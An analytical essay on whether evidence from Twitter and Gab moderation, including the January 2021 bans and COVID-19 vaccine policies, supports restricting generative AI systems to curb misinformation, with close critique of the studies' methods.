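# Deplatforming and Reach Reduction as a Precedent for Restricting AI Systems That Generate Misinformation

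## The argument from social media moderation to AI restrictions

Deplatforming means banning an account, a community or a whole site from a service it depends on. Reach reduction leaves the content up but shows it to fewer people, for example by ranking it lower or blocking reshares. Social media companies used both against misleading news, and used them heavily in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic and around a US presidential election. Researchers collected posts from before and after these measures, so there is now evidence of what happened.

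Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, can also produce misleading content. Their providers can restrict them by having them decline requests, limiting their use or switching them off. One argument for doing so is that banning accounts and hiding posts on social media reduced the circulation of bad information, so restricting AI systems should reduce it too.

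Arguments about AI policy often appeal to the record of social media moderation. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, argue that lessons from moderating platforms can help prevent some harms from AI. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created as an outside check on its moderation. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) argues for using the platform evidence in AI policy generally, while Napoli and Adi, in *On moving fast and breaking things . . . again*, look to the same history for mistakes to avoid. Officials have made the connection too. According to PBS's *Europe calls for tech companies to fight disinformation by labeling AI-generated content*, the European Commission's Vera Jourova asked companies that had signed the EU's voluntary agreement on disinformation to build safeguards into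 their chatbots. Most of these appeals are broad and cover measures such as complaint procedures and the use of outside experts. The narrower claim, that restricting AI systems will reduce misinformation because restricting accounts and posts did, depends on several separate premises, and the evidence for them comes from quite different sources.

### Deplatforming and reach reduction

In *Deplatforming*, Rogers (2020) uses the term for the removal of an account that has broken a platform's rules, which is the usual case. In May 2019, for instance, Facebook and Instagram removed Alex Jones, the conspiracy broadcaster behind InfoWars, and several other far-right figures. A platform can also close a community, as Reddit did in 2015 with two forums that had broken its harassment policy. Suppliers can drop a whole site. In 2018, GoDaddy dropped the social network Gab after a man who had posted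 antisemitic messages there murdered eleven people in a Pittsburgh synagogue. Gab later came back online with its domain at another firm (Michigan Public, *Social Media Site Gab Is Surging*, 2021).

Reach reduction gets less attention than deplatforming, partly because platforms prefer not to discuss it. In *Do Not Recommend?*, Gillespie (2022) describes how platforms identify content they consider not quite bad enough to remove, then keep it out of recommendations, search results or automatically ranked feeds. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer such videos, citing miracle cures and flat-earth claims as examples. The videos stayed on the site. Twitter similarly restricted posts about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret war between Donald Trump and a ring of satanic child traffickers. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), the company said such accounts would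 have "limited visibility across search, replies, and on timelines" and would not be recommended to other users.

Facebook's reason for demoting the material instead of deleting it was that posts attract more engagement the closer they come to the edge of what the rules allow, wherever the company puts that edge, so a stricter rule would only move the problem. Gillespie doubts that people's tastes work this way, and notes that the theory conveniently presents the problem as nobody's fault. Outside researchers can see when a banned account stops posting, but they often cannot tell which posts a platform has demoted, because a demoted post looks the same as any other.

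### Twitter and Gab in 2020 and 2021

On Twitter, renamed X in 2023, people post short public messages, follow one another and share messages by retweeting them. Gab launched in August 2016 as an alternative with much the same design. *What is Gab?* (Zannettou, Bradlyn and colleagues, 2018) describes messages of up to 300 characters that are sent to followers and that users can vote up or down, as on Reddit. From the start, Gab's operators welcomed people banned by Twitter and other sites.

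Gab is much smaller than Twitter. *Key facts about Gab* (St. Aubin and Stocking, 2023) reports that in a May 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 11% of US adults had heard of Gab and 1% regularly got news there, compared with 14% who regularly got news on Twitter.

Twitter tightened its rules on misinformation in stages. In May 2020, with *Updating our approach to misleading information*, it began attaching labels and warnings to disputed or misleading posts about COVID-19. Late that year it said it would remove the most harmful falsehoods about the new vaccines and label others. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, it suspended more than 70,000 accounts that shared QAnon material. It also stopped users from replying to, liking or retweeting posts that broke its election rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Twitter blocks 70,000 QAnon accounts after U.S. Capitol riot* (2021).

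Twitter introduced a strike system for vaccine misinformation in March 2021, according to the BBC's *Anti-Covid vaccine tweets face five-strikes ban policy*. A post that Twitter labelled as harmful cost its author one strike, and a post that it deleted cost two. Two or three strikes locked the account for 12 hours, four locked it for a week, and five led to a permanent ban. The Associated Press' *Twitter cracks down on COVID vaccine misinformation* (2021) reports that human reviewers judged the posts at first and that Twitter planned to automate the work later. It is unclear how strictly Twitter enforced these rules. Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning think tank, told the BBC that fewer than one in twenty of the COVID posts his group had reported the year before led to any action. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 policy on 23 November 2022.

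Gab had almost no comparable rules. Zannettou and colleagues list four prohibitions: illegal pornography, promoting terrorism, threats, and publishing other people's private information. Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, told NPR in January 2021 that the site removed illegal activity but would not take down opinions. When Pew's researchers audited seven alternative platforms in 2022, Gab was the only one where they found no example of content being removed for misinformation or offensiveness. Etta, Cinelli and colleagues chose the two sites for *Comparing the Impact of Social Media Regulations on News Consumption* because they had similar features but roughly represented strict and lax moderation. The sites also had very different users, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

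### Counting misinformation by its source

Nobody can fact-check millions of posts one at a time, so researchers mostly rely on ratings of news outlets instead of checking each claim. They collect posts that contain links, look up how organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate the reliability of each linked site, and count the links to poorly rated outlets, called "questionable sources".

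Researchers can use the same counts to classify people. *Evaluating Twitter's COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Removal Policy* (2023) called an account "misinformative" if more than 10% of its tweets linked to misinformative websites.

The method takes few resources, works at scale, and should give two teams the same answer if they use the same ratings and posts. But it uses links to bad outlets as a proxy for false claims. If 200 of 1,000 posts contain a link, the study misses any lie in the other 800, whether typed or in a screenshot. Among the 200, an accurate football report from a questionable source counts as misinformation, and so does a post that links to an absurd story in order to mock it. A false story from a respected newspaper counts as reliable news. Comparisons over time can still work if these errors stay roughly constant, but a ban could change them, for instance if users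 respond by posting screenshots instead of links.

This weakness matters more for AI-generated misinformation. A fabricated photograph or a paragraph of invented medical advice pasted into a post has no outlet behind it and doesn't need to include a link, so a count of links to questionable sources could stay flat while such material increased.

### Estimating the effect of a ban

If links to questionable sources fall after a ban, the ban may have caused the fall, or people may have lost interest in the subject. Studies in this literature repeatedly use two research designs to distinguish between these explanations.

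Difference-in-differences compares the before-and-after change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose the followers of some banned accounts shared 50 questionable links a day before the bans and 30 afterwards, a drop of 20. Over the same weeks, similar users who followed none of those accounts went from 40 to 32, a drop of 8. The method assumes that the followers' sharing would also have dropped by 8 without the bans, and attributes the remaining 12 to the bans. The estimate is valid only if that assumption holds, which nobody can observe directly. The effect on followers is a spillover, a change in the behaviour of people whom the platform did not restrict, and spillovers can also reach the comparison group. If the comparison users had been seeing the banned accounts' posts through retweets, the bans caused part of their drop of 8, and 12 underestimates the effect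 on followers.

An interrupted time series projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened after the intervention, so it needs no second group. If weekly questionable links run 100,000, 98,000, 96,000 and 94,000 before a platform acts, the trend points to 92,000, 90,000 and 88,000 for the next three weeks. If the real figures are 82,000, 80,000 and 78,000, the estimated effect is 10,000 fewer links a week. (Subtracting the average after from the average before would give 17,000, because it would include a decline that was already under way.) The estimate can be wrong if something else happens around the same time. Twitter's bans of January 2021 fell between the Capitol riot and the presidential inauguration, and either event could have changed what people posted. Some researchers therefore use a comparative interrupted time series, which adds a comparison group and looks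 for a break in one trend that is missing from the other. The evaluation of Twitter's vaccine policy used this design.

### Restrictions on AI systems

Someone might ask an AI system for fifty fake local news stories saying that a polling station has closed. In a refusal, the system declines to write them. Throttling limits how much, how fast or by whom the system can be used. If the provider allowed each account five articles a day, one account would need ten days to produce the fifty stories. An account ban removes one customer's access without affecting anyone else's, perhaps after the provider notices a run of near-identical stories about polling stations. Withdrawal makes the system unavailable to everyone, or to everyone in a country, as when a provider switches it off nationally until the election is over.

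The written rules behind such measures are less detailed than the platforms' rules were. Carozza and Nossel put Meta's use policy for its AI at just over three pages, compared with roughly 80 pages of standards for its social media. Sessa's *Terms of (dis)service*, written for the research group EU DisinfoLab, compared the misinformation rules of 11 chatbots and found that they seldom define misinformation even where they mention it. The rules also do not make clear how long suspensions last or how a suspension differs from a termination.

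Whether a provider can restrict a model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse requests, count them, trace them to an account or stop answering. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run. Its developer can train it to refuse certain requests before release, but a user with some skill can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot ration, ban or recall a copy on somebody else's machine.

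The two uses also mislead different people. In production use, someone has the system make content and then publishes it, as with the polling-station stories, and the people misled are readers who may never have used the system. In answer use, the person who asks the system for information may come away with a false belief. For example, Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* reports that chatbots gave wrong voter registration dates before the 2024 European Parliament elections. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) also discusses deepfakes and the vulnerability of chatbots under separate headings.

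The record of platform moderation bears more directly on the use of AI to produce content than on chatbots' answers. Carozza and Nossel point out that moderation deals mainly with what users may post, while disputes over chatbots centre on what the system tells the user. When a chatbot declines to answer a question about voting, it withholds its own answer rather than hiding someone else's post, and the effect depends on where the person looks next.

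### The precedent argument

Written out in steps, the argument from platforms to AI runs like this:

1. Moderation reduced engagement with questionable sources on the platforms that practised it.
2. Displacement, the movement of restricted users or activity to another service, did not cancel the gain.
3. Restricting an AI system works by the same mechanism.
4. The alternatives open to restricted AI users are no better for spreading misinformation than Gab was for banned Twitter users.
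5. So restricting AI systems will reduce misinformation.

Platform research addresses the claim about engagement more directly than the argument's other claims. Relevant work includes comparisons of Twitter with Gab, studies of reach reduction, and natural experiments, in which a platform restricts some users and not others for its own reasons and researchers measure the result. Even a clear finding would not fully support the argument's conclusion about misinformation, because the studies count links to questionable sources rather than misinformation itself.

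Studying displacement requires following particular users from one site to the next. Rogers describes a dispute in which critics say deplatforming draws attention to whatever it suppresses and hardens followers' convictions, while defenders say it cleans up the original platform and sends extreme voices to places where fewer people hear them. How much of the gain survives displacement depends on three quantities. The switch share is the proportion of restricted activity that moves elsewhere. The output ratio is the amount of misleading content each mover produces after the move relative to before. The audience ratio is the size of the new audience relative to the old one. For example, a banned user can post twice as much on Gab and still reach far fewer people.

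The claim that AI restrictions work by the same mechanism is partly conceptual, so assessing it requires theory as well as evidence from the few occasions when a population suddenly lost access to an AI system. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn From the Techlash* draws a contrast that gives an obvious reason for doubt: social media amplified what users made, while AI systems generate content themselves. When an AI system refuses a request, the user therefore loses a writing tool rather than the audience they would lose in a Twitter ban.

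Evidence about the alternatives to a restricted AI system comes from case reports and controlled tests. The case reports record which tools people used in influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to sway public opinion. The tests check whether a second AI system will do what the first one declined to do. Gab offers one such alternative. It launched 91 chatbots in January 2024, and many of them promoted Holocaust denial or anti-vaccination claims, according to the advocacy report *Antisemitism on Gab* (2025). Someone whom a mainstream chatbot refuses can get the text from a Gab chatbot and post it on X, under the same account and to the same followers. The text might be worse or take longer to produce, but it would reach an audience of nearly the same size.

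## Comparing news engagement on Twitter and Gab

Etta and colleagues' comparison of Twitter and Gab offers the most direct support for the claim that moderation reduced engagement with questionable sources. They conclude that moderation on Twitter "produces a significant reduction of questionable content" and so leads users there to attach themselves to reliable sources. The two sites differed greatly, but it is much less clear that moderation caused the difference, and some of the study's own tests fit poorly with its conclusions.

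Etta and colleagues first released the work in 2021 as *News consumption and social media regulations policy*. They kept the causal claim when they published it under its new title in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Computational Social Systems* in June 2023.

### Questionable links on the two sites

The posts are about COVID-19 and date from January to September 2020. About 1.1 million posts with links came from Twitter and 130,000 from Gab. The team checked the links against a list of 814 questionable and 1,924 reliable outlets. Most of the Twitter posts linked to unrated sites and were excluded, which left 244,430. Of those, 25,121 (10%) linked to questionable outlets. On Gab, 83,784 posts remained, and 49,772 (59%) linked to questionable outlets.

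A share of questionable links nearly six times as high does not mean six times as many falsehoods. Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues (2022), in *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation*, tested how well outlet ratings predict false claims by reading 3,000 posts from those two sites. About 5% of posts that linked to the more credible outlets contained a false claim. Posts that linked to "not credible" outlets were 3.67 times as likely to contain one, which works out at roughly 20%. If those rates applied to the rated posts on Twitter and Gab, about 7% of the Twitter posts and 14% of the Gab posts would contain a false claim. The gap would then be twofold. (The real one may be wider, since the 3,000 posts included none from Gab, where a questionable link could be more likely to carry a falsehood.)

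### Users and their neighbours

The team also gave each user a leaning score, *q*, which is the share of the user's rated posts that link to questionable outlets. It runs from 0, if all the rated links go to reliable outlets, to 1, if they all go to questionable ones. For example, if a user posted 25 links, ten of them to rated outlets, and four of those ten went to questionable outlets, *q* would be 4/10, or 0.4. The fifteen links to unrated outlets would not affect the score.

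The neighbourhood average is the mean *q* of the accounts connected to the user in the study's network. If this user has four neighbours with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the neighbourhood average is 0.6, and the user appears at the point (0.4, 0.6) on a plot of the two measures.

On that plot, Gab's users are most concentrated near (0.6, 0.6), and Twitter's near zero on both axes. Etta and colleagues describe the Twitter pattern as segregation toward reliable content. They write that Gab users of any leaning follow people who lean slightly toward questionable news.

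The plots add less to the 59% and 10% figures than they seem to. If Gab users chose their connections at random, every neighbourhood average would be close to the average for the whole site, whatever the user's own score. That average is probably around 0.6, since 59% of rated posts on Gab are questionable, though this estimate could be slightly off because prolific users count for more in a share of posts than in an average over users. On a site split into echo chambers, users would have neighbours with scores close to their own, whether 0.1 or 0.9. The team's results for Gab look more like the random case. Twitter's cluster near zero is also what one would expect on a site where most people rarely link to questionable outlets.

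### Engagement with each post

If Twitter's moderation turned people toward reliable sources, questionable posts there should get less engagement than reliable ones. The team tested this by comparing whole distributions, meaning how many posts of each kind got no likes, a few, or thousands. On both Gab and Twitter, questionable and reliable posts had similar distributions. For likes per post on Twitter, the p-value was 0.70, meaning that if the two kinds of post drew likes in the same way, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 70% of the time.

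One test on Twitter did find a difference (p < 0.001), but it compared the likes users received rather than the likes on each post. A user's likes depend on how often they post and how many followers they have, so this result is weak evidence that Twitter's readers had turned away from questionable material.

Etta and colleagues also measured how long users kept returning to comment on the same kind of post. They used survival curves, which medical researchers use to track how long patients live after a treatment. Users' persistence differed between questionable and reliable sources. The researchers describe Twitter's commenters as attached to reliable sources, and Gab's users as engaging with both kinds but slightly preferring the questionable ones, perhaps to attack them as well as to endorse them.

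This result is less settled than it looks. *Information Consumption and Social Response in a Segregated Environment*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Etta, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2020), ran the persistence analysis on Gab alone, using 116,343 posts from January to March 2020. It concluded that the source made no difference, but it reports p-values at or below 0.05, which would usually indicate a difference. Either the inequality sign is a misprint or the researchers misread the test. The paper also scored the wording of comments as positive or negative. Negative comments dominated under both kinds of post, with no detectable difference between them (p = 0.73).

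Engagement per post and total engagement are also different measures. Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020) report both for the first weeks of the pandemic in *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, using data from five platforms up to 14 February 2020.

| Platform | Questionable share of rated posts | Reactions per questionable post | Reactions per reliable post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 38% | 5.6 | 1.4 |
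| Twitter | 10% | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| YouTube | 6.4% | about 14,000 | about 39,000 |
| Instagram | 5% | not given | not given |
| Reddit | 4.5% | 22.7 | 40.1 |

Twitter had about 11 questionable posts for every 100 reliable ones, and the questionable posts drew about 11 reactions for every 100 to reliable posts. Readers reacted to each questionable post about as much as to a reliable one. Questionable sources got little engagement on Twitter because there were few such posts. Gab had 70 questionable posts for every 100 reliable ones, and the questionable posts drew 272 reactions for every 100 to reliable posts.

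That fourfold advantage per post on Gab can be consistent with the later finding of similar distributions, because a few viral posts can raise an average without changing most of the distribution. In the Gab-only study, Etta and colleagues found that likes on the two kinds of post followed almost the same curve, yet questionable posts received more likes on average.

The flat figures on Twitter matter more for the AI argument. If a platform shows questionable posts to fewer people, each post should get fewer reactions, other things being equal. Neither data set shows much sign of this. Perhaps the people who share such links have keener followers, who made up for any lost reach. But if moderation accounts for Twitter's low total, it probably worked by making questionable posts rarer, through removals, bans or deterrence.

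### The rules Twitter had in 2020

The paper cites a 2021 policy page for Twitter's rules, but its data end before then. By the time of that page, Twitter had its strike system. Twitter announced its plan to remove debunked vaccine claims only on 16 December 2020, according to Michigan Public's *Twitter To Remove Or Place Warning Labels On COVID Vaccine Conspiracy Tweets* (2020). Neither the strike system nor the removal plan could have affected posts from the spring or summer of 2020.

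Twitter's rules during the study period were narrower. Reuters (2021) describes earlier guidance under which the company aimed to remove demonstrably false content with the highest risk of causing harm. From May 2020, Twitter also put labels and warnings on disputed posts.

The BBC reported that Twitter had removed just over 8,400 tweets under those earlier rules by March 2021. A rough calculation suggests that such removals could explain little of the gap. If Twitter's users had started out with Gab's mix of links, the 219,000 reliable posts in the Twitter sample would have come with about 321,000 questionable ones. The team found only 25,000, so Twitter would have had to remove about 296,000 posts from this sample alone, roughly 35 times as many as it removed from the entire site.

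Users faced other pressures besides removal. Reuters also reports that Twitter challenged 11.5 million accounts, which usually means asking the owner to prove that an account is genuine, and some people will have held back a post because they expected trouble. If moderation explains the difference in engagement between Twitter and Gab, these other pressures would have to account for nearly all of it, but the study measured neither.

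### Who was already on Gab

Gab's users differed from Twitter's for years before COVID-19. *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (Lima, Reis and colleagues, 2018) draws on the profiles and posts of 171,920 Gab users, collected in August 2017. Just over half had joined between October and December 2016, around Donald Trump's election. The paper estimates the politics of 16,804 users in the sample by matching their names to Twitter accounts, and classes 37.1% as conservative, 17.4% as liberal and the rest as moderate. That is about 2.1 conservatives per liberal, compared with 0.8 among Facebook's US users. The method covers only people with working Twitter accounts, so it probably misses those Twitter had banned, and Gab as a whole may have leaned further right.

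Lima and colleagues found 29 people on Gab whom two American monitoring groups, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Anti-Defamation League, had listed as extremists. Four of them were among the ten most followed accounts, and about 35% of all users followed at least one of the 29. Zannettou and colleagues studied 22 million Gab posts from August 2016 to January 2018 and found hate words in 5.4% of them, 2.4 times the rate on Twitter.

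In Lima's data on Gab, the most common news source was USSA News, an obscure right-wing site, with 16.4% of the links in news posts. Breitbart had 5.2%, Infowars 1.9% and Reuters 0.5%. One account that mostly shared USSA News stories had posted 59,378 times, so a few people could greatly change USSA News's share. Zannettou and colleagues also found that Gab users linked to Breitbart, The Gateway Pundit and Infowars more often than to Fox News.

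Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings these researchers use, classes Breitbart as questionable. Someone who joined Gab in 2016 to share Breitbart stories, and was still sharing them in 2020, therefore adds to Gab's 59% without having changed. The same person might have posted the same links on Twitter if Gab had never existed, or might never have wanted to be on Twitter. We can't tell which is true by comparing the two sites in 2020. This is called the self-selection problem, because people choose their platform for reasons that also affect what they post.

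Differences in data collection also complicate the comparison. In their Gab-only study, Etta and colleagues started from search terms, picked relevant hashtags by hand and downloaded the posts that used them. This sample favours people who use hashtags, who may well be the ones trying hardest to spread a story. In the two-platform study, the team changed how it collected Gab posts in June 2020, partway through the study period. Ratings covered about 64% of the Gab posts but only 22% of the Twitter posts, so the Twitter figure describes a small and possibly unusual part of what people linked to there.

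### The case for a moderation effect

One could defend the authors' reading by arguing that self-selection is part of how moderation works. Twitter was banning people long before the pandemic, and some of them moved to Gab. Others may have left because they disliked the rules, or stayed and learned what they could get away with. On this view, the populations differ partly because the rules differ, and controlling for who uses each site would remove some of the effect being measured.

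This seems right for Twitter's own pages, but less so for the total amount of questionable material in circulation. A person who moves from Twitter to Gab and keeps posting the same links lowers Twitter's share and raises Gab's. The gap between the sites would widen even though the number of questionable links had stayed the same.

The figures also give slight support to the idea that Twitter's new rules prevented a rise in questionable news like the one on Gab. Up to mid-February 2020, Cinelli and colleagues put the questionable share at 10% on Twitter and 38% on Gab. For January to September, the later study's figures come to 10% and 59%. In a crude difference-in-differences comparison, Gab's share rose by 21 points while Twitter's did not change.

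This is weak evidence. The early Gab figure comes from fewer than 2,000 rated posts, and the change in data collection that June could alone have shifted the later figure. The design also works only if Twitter would have followed Gab's trend had it left COVID-19 posts alone, which seems unlikely because the two groups of users are so different. In the early figures, Twitter's questionable share was already about 10% before its main COVID-19 measures, so those measures can't explain why it started so much lower than Gab's.

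Broniatowski and colleagues come closer to a before-and-after comparison on Twitter. They compared posts about COVID-19 from 8 March to 1 May 2020 with posts about other health topics from the same weeks of 2019. The COVID-19 tweets were 0.37 times as likely to link to "not credible" outlets. Twitter's guidance may have contributed, but the two sets of posts differed in topic as well as year. Links to government and academic sites were also 3.5 times as common in the COVID-19 tweets, as one would expect when health agencies are prominent in the news. Facebook saw a similar drop in links to "not credible" outlets, and almost all of the 2020 weeks came before Twitter's labels.

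### Other platforms

Any other difference between one strict site and one lax site could explain the data as well as moderation does. Cinelli and colleagues class Reddit with Gab as less regulated, yet Reddit had the lowest share of questionable posts among their five platforms, less than half of Twitter's. Its users also reacted less to questionable posts than to reliable ones. A researcher comparing only Twitter and Reddit could have concluded that lax moderation reduces engagement with questionable sources.

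Platforms with broadly similar policies also differ. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (Yang, Pierri and colleagues, 2020) compared Twitter with Facebook and found that different low-credibility sources were popular on each. Some such variation would presumably exist whatever the rules were, and comparing two platforms is not enough to estimate how much.

More recent work suggests that differences in who uses each platform explain much of the difference in the news shared there. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) examined political links on six platforms, not including Gab, around the 2020 and 2024 US elections. On Twitter, the share of links to left-leaning outlets fell from 16% to 10%, and the share to left-of-centre outlets fell from 48% to 34%. Users who stayed changed their leanings relatively little. Combining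 Twitter's 2024 users with those of Bluesky, a newer and strongly left-leaning rival, produced a spread of opinion similar to Twitter's in 2020. The researchers call this platform sorting, meaning that people increasingly settle on platforms that suit their politics. The news shared on a site can therefore change a lot because some people leave and others arrive, even if hardly anyone changes their mind. Twitter also loosened its rules between the two elections, so even comparing Twitter with its own past would not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of users leaving.

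### Comparing a strict and a lax AI system

Researchers could make the same kind of comparison between an AI system that refuses to write misleading articles and one that rarely refuses anything. They would have one advantage over the Twitter and Gab team, because they could send identical requests to both systems and so remove the effect of users' choices. The results would show what each system will write, but not how much less misleading material exists because the strict one refuses.

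They might turn to usage records for that, but the self-selection problem returns there. Suppose that each system has 50 users who each produce ten fake news stories a week, or 500 per system, and that the strict provider then starts refusing. If all 50 of its users switch to the lax system and continue at the same rate, the strict system will produce no fake stories and the lax one 1,000, so the total will not change. If all 50 give up instead, the strict system will produce none and the lax one 500, so the total will halve. The gap between the systems is wider in the first case, which makes the refusals look more effective there even though they did not reduce the total. To tell the two cases apart, someone who saw only the later figures would also need to know how many fake stories the lax system's users were producing before the refusals began, or where the refused users went.

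## Natural experiments on Twitter's bans and removals

Following the same users before and after a platform acts avoids one weakness of comparing Twitter with Gab, because differences that existed all along can't explain a sudden change. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts between 8 and 12 January, including Donald Trump's, which gave researchers an unusually large case to study. Several teams were already collecting tweets for other reasons, so they had data from before and after the bans.

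The studies reached different conclusions, mostly because they measured different things over different lengths of time. One team found that misinformation fell, even among people Twitter had not banned. Another found that vaccine sceptics produced a growing share of vaccine tweets for almost two years. A third found that people's news sharing became more partisan at first and then less so.

### A quarter of the misinformation

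*Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) studied a panel of more than 500,000 active US users. The researchers had matched the accounts to voter registration records to make sure real people ran them. Like most researchers in this field, they counted links to misinformation sites rather than false claims.

Published figures for the panel's size vary. Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, which carries the publisher's press release, gives 599,686 users. Danelski (2024), in *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse*, written for the university of two of the researchers, gives about 550,000. According to the press release, Twitter banned 1,361 panel members, or about 0.25%, a percentage that fits the smaller total better.

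Those 1,361 people had shared 24.13% of the panel's misinformation. On average, a banned user had shared nearly 130 times as much misinformation as a user who kept their account. According to the release, the banned users also produced 4.35% of "content on Twitter", which presumably means the panel's content, since so few people are unlikely to have produced that much of the whole site's. They posted a lot, and an unusually large share of what they posted was misinformation.

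Misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines was similarly concentrated. For *One year of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on Twitter*, Pierri, DeVerna and colleagues (2022) collected 294 million English-language tweets about the vaccines from 2021. On an average day, about 800 accounts that Twitter had verified as authentic and notable drew roughly 35% of all reshares of misinformation. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s account alone drew more than 13% of the retweets. This was after the January bans, so removing one set of prolific accounts had not made misinformation on Twitter any less dependent on a few people.

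If misleading AI content also comes mostly from a small number of customers, a provider could prevent much of it by banning them, without refusing similar requests from everyone else. We can't tell from the Twitter figures whether AI misuse is that concentrated. Anyone on Twitter could also see who was posting what, whereas only the provider can see what a customer asks an AI system to write.

The New Statesman examined accounts that had promoted claims of fraud in the 2020 election and found that 71% of those Twitter suspended belonged to a cluster linked to QAnon. Of the 100 most influential promoters, 99 belonged to a more mainstream group, and Twitter had suspended only 12 of those 99. McCabe and colleagues therefore measured what happened after a purge that left most of the leading promoters on the platform.

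### The effect on followers

David Lazer, who led the research, reported a fall of about 50% in the sharing of misinformation links after the bans, according to Northeastern University's *Banning Twitter users reduced misinformation and improved discourse after Jan. 6*. If the banned users had disappeared and nobody else had changed, the fall would have been about 24%. So everyone else's sharing must also have dropped, by roughly a third. (This is approximate, because the 24% describes the panel's posts over the election season, and the banned users may have accounted for more of them by early January.)

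Part of that extra drop seems to have come from followers. Among panel members who kept their accounts, 26.4% had followed at least one banned user. McCabe and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare these followers with other users and found that the followers' sharing of misinformation fell after the bans. This spillover effect appeared in retweets, according to the press release.

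Some of the drop in sharing must be mechanical, because the ban cut off the supply of posts. A person who retweeted Trump's claims about the election every morning had nothing of his to retweet once the account was gone. They may not have changed their mind, or even noticed that they were sharing less. The ban still reduced how many of those claims their followers saw, which was presumably the purpose.

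An AI system's refusal could have a similar effect only if it stopped someone from publishing a fake story that their followers could otherwise have shared.

### The riot and the ban

The main difficulty in estimating the bans' causal effect is that they began two days after the riot. McCabe's team also used a discontinuity design, looking for a sudden break in the trend when the bans began. But by then Congress had certified the election result, the police were looking for rioters, and some of Trump's supporters may have been ashamed of what they had seen. Any of these could have made people post less about a stolen election. The researchers say they therefore cannot identify the size of the causal effect.

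Researchers can run placebo tests, repeating the calculation for dates when nothing happened or for posts on unrelated subjects, to check that their method doesn't find a sudden drop everywhere. If these tests find no drop, they show that something happened to misinformation in that week of January, but not whether the ban or the riot caused it.

Difference-in-differences helps a little more, because everyone in the panel lived through the riot, but followers of the banned accounts had already been sharing more misinformation than other users, so their sharing could fall by more. Suppose followers went from ten links a week to five while other users went from two to one. The estimated effect of the bans would be a drop of four links a week, even though both groups had halved their sharing.

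According to Danelski, however, Trump's followers went from sharing more misinformation than the panel average to sharing less, which does not fit an equal percentage fall. That makes a real spillover more likely, but the followers may instead have reacted more strongly to the riot itself.

*Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that misinformation sharing fell immediately after Trump's victory in 2016 but stayed relatively high between the November 2020 election and 6 January. This difference does not establish that misinformation would have continued without the bans. Trump's supporters were still trying to overturn the result in December 2020 but had much less chance of succeeding by late January, so a decline like the one in 2016 may have been about to start anyway.

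There is fairly good evidence that the bans reduced misinformation on Twitter in the following weeks. The banned accounts had supplied a large part of that misinformation and could no longer post, and their followers could no longer retweet them. The share of the 50% fall caused by the bans is unknown.

### People who left

McCabe's team also found that many people who had spread misinformation but had not been banned left Twitter. Danelski reports that the panel's number of "supersharers", the top 0.1% of misinformation sharers, fell from about 600 by more than half after the bans, and that the number of people who shared QAnon material fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

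It is unclear how much of either drop came from people choosing to leave. Graphika's *Disqualified* reported that 8,859 of 13,856 QAnon accounts the network analysis company had mapped the previous spring were inactive by 21 January. The company believed that Twitter had removed the vast majority of those in its latest round of bans, and that users had closed some of the others themselves.

Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, followed people who had given their Twitter usernames in a survey around the 2020 election. By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 accounts had dropped out, meaning they no longer existed or hadn't posted in the year after the bans. Conservatives were significantly more likely to have dropped out.

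Misinformation on Twitter falls when people who spread it leave, but Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that increases on other platforms might offset the reduction. Gab did grow after the bans. Buntain and Snegovaya found few signs that users had moved. Sixteen accounts linked to Gab, BitChute or Parler before the bans and 23 did afterwards, and only two did so more than ten times. But the researchers counted links posted on Twitter, so they would have missed anyone who moved to Gab and stopped tweeting.

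### Vaccine tweets over almost three years

McCabe's data end in February 2021. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied a much longer period, from February 2020 to December 2022, using more than 400 million tweets about vaccines from 6.7 million accounts. An algorithm sorted accounts that retweeted one another into 25 communities, which the team labelled by reading the profiles of their most active members. The communities included sceptical doctors, Canadian sceptics and US public health agencies.

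The team separated two phases of Twitter's policy. From late December 2020 to the end of February 2021, Twitter removed false posts about vaccines. From March 2021 to November 2022, it also used its "five strikes" rule to ban people who repeatedly broke the policy. For each phase, the researchers ran a comparative interrupted time series, pairing each sceptical community with a similar pro-vaccine one. Since Twitter kept deleting posts in the later phase, they also used its monthly counts of deleted posts and suspended accounts to estimate the effects of deletions and bans separately. The results largely agreed with those of the first analysis.

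Sceptical communities produced roughly 25% of the sampled tweets before the policy and roughly 60% by the end of 2022. Their posts also became about 2.5 times as viral, from one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. During the "five strikes" phase, the quality of the outlets that all six sceptical communities linked to fell below the projected trend.

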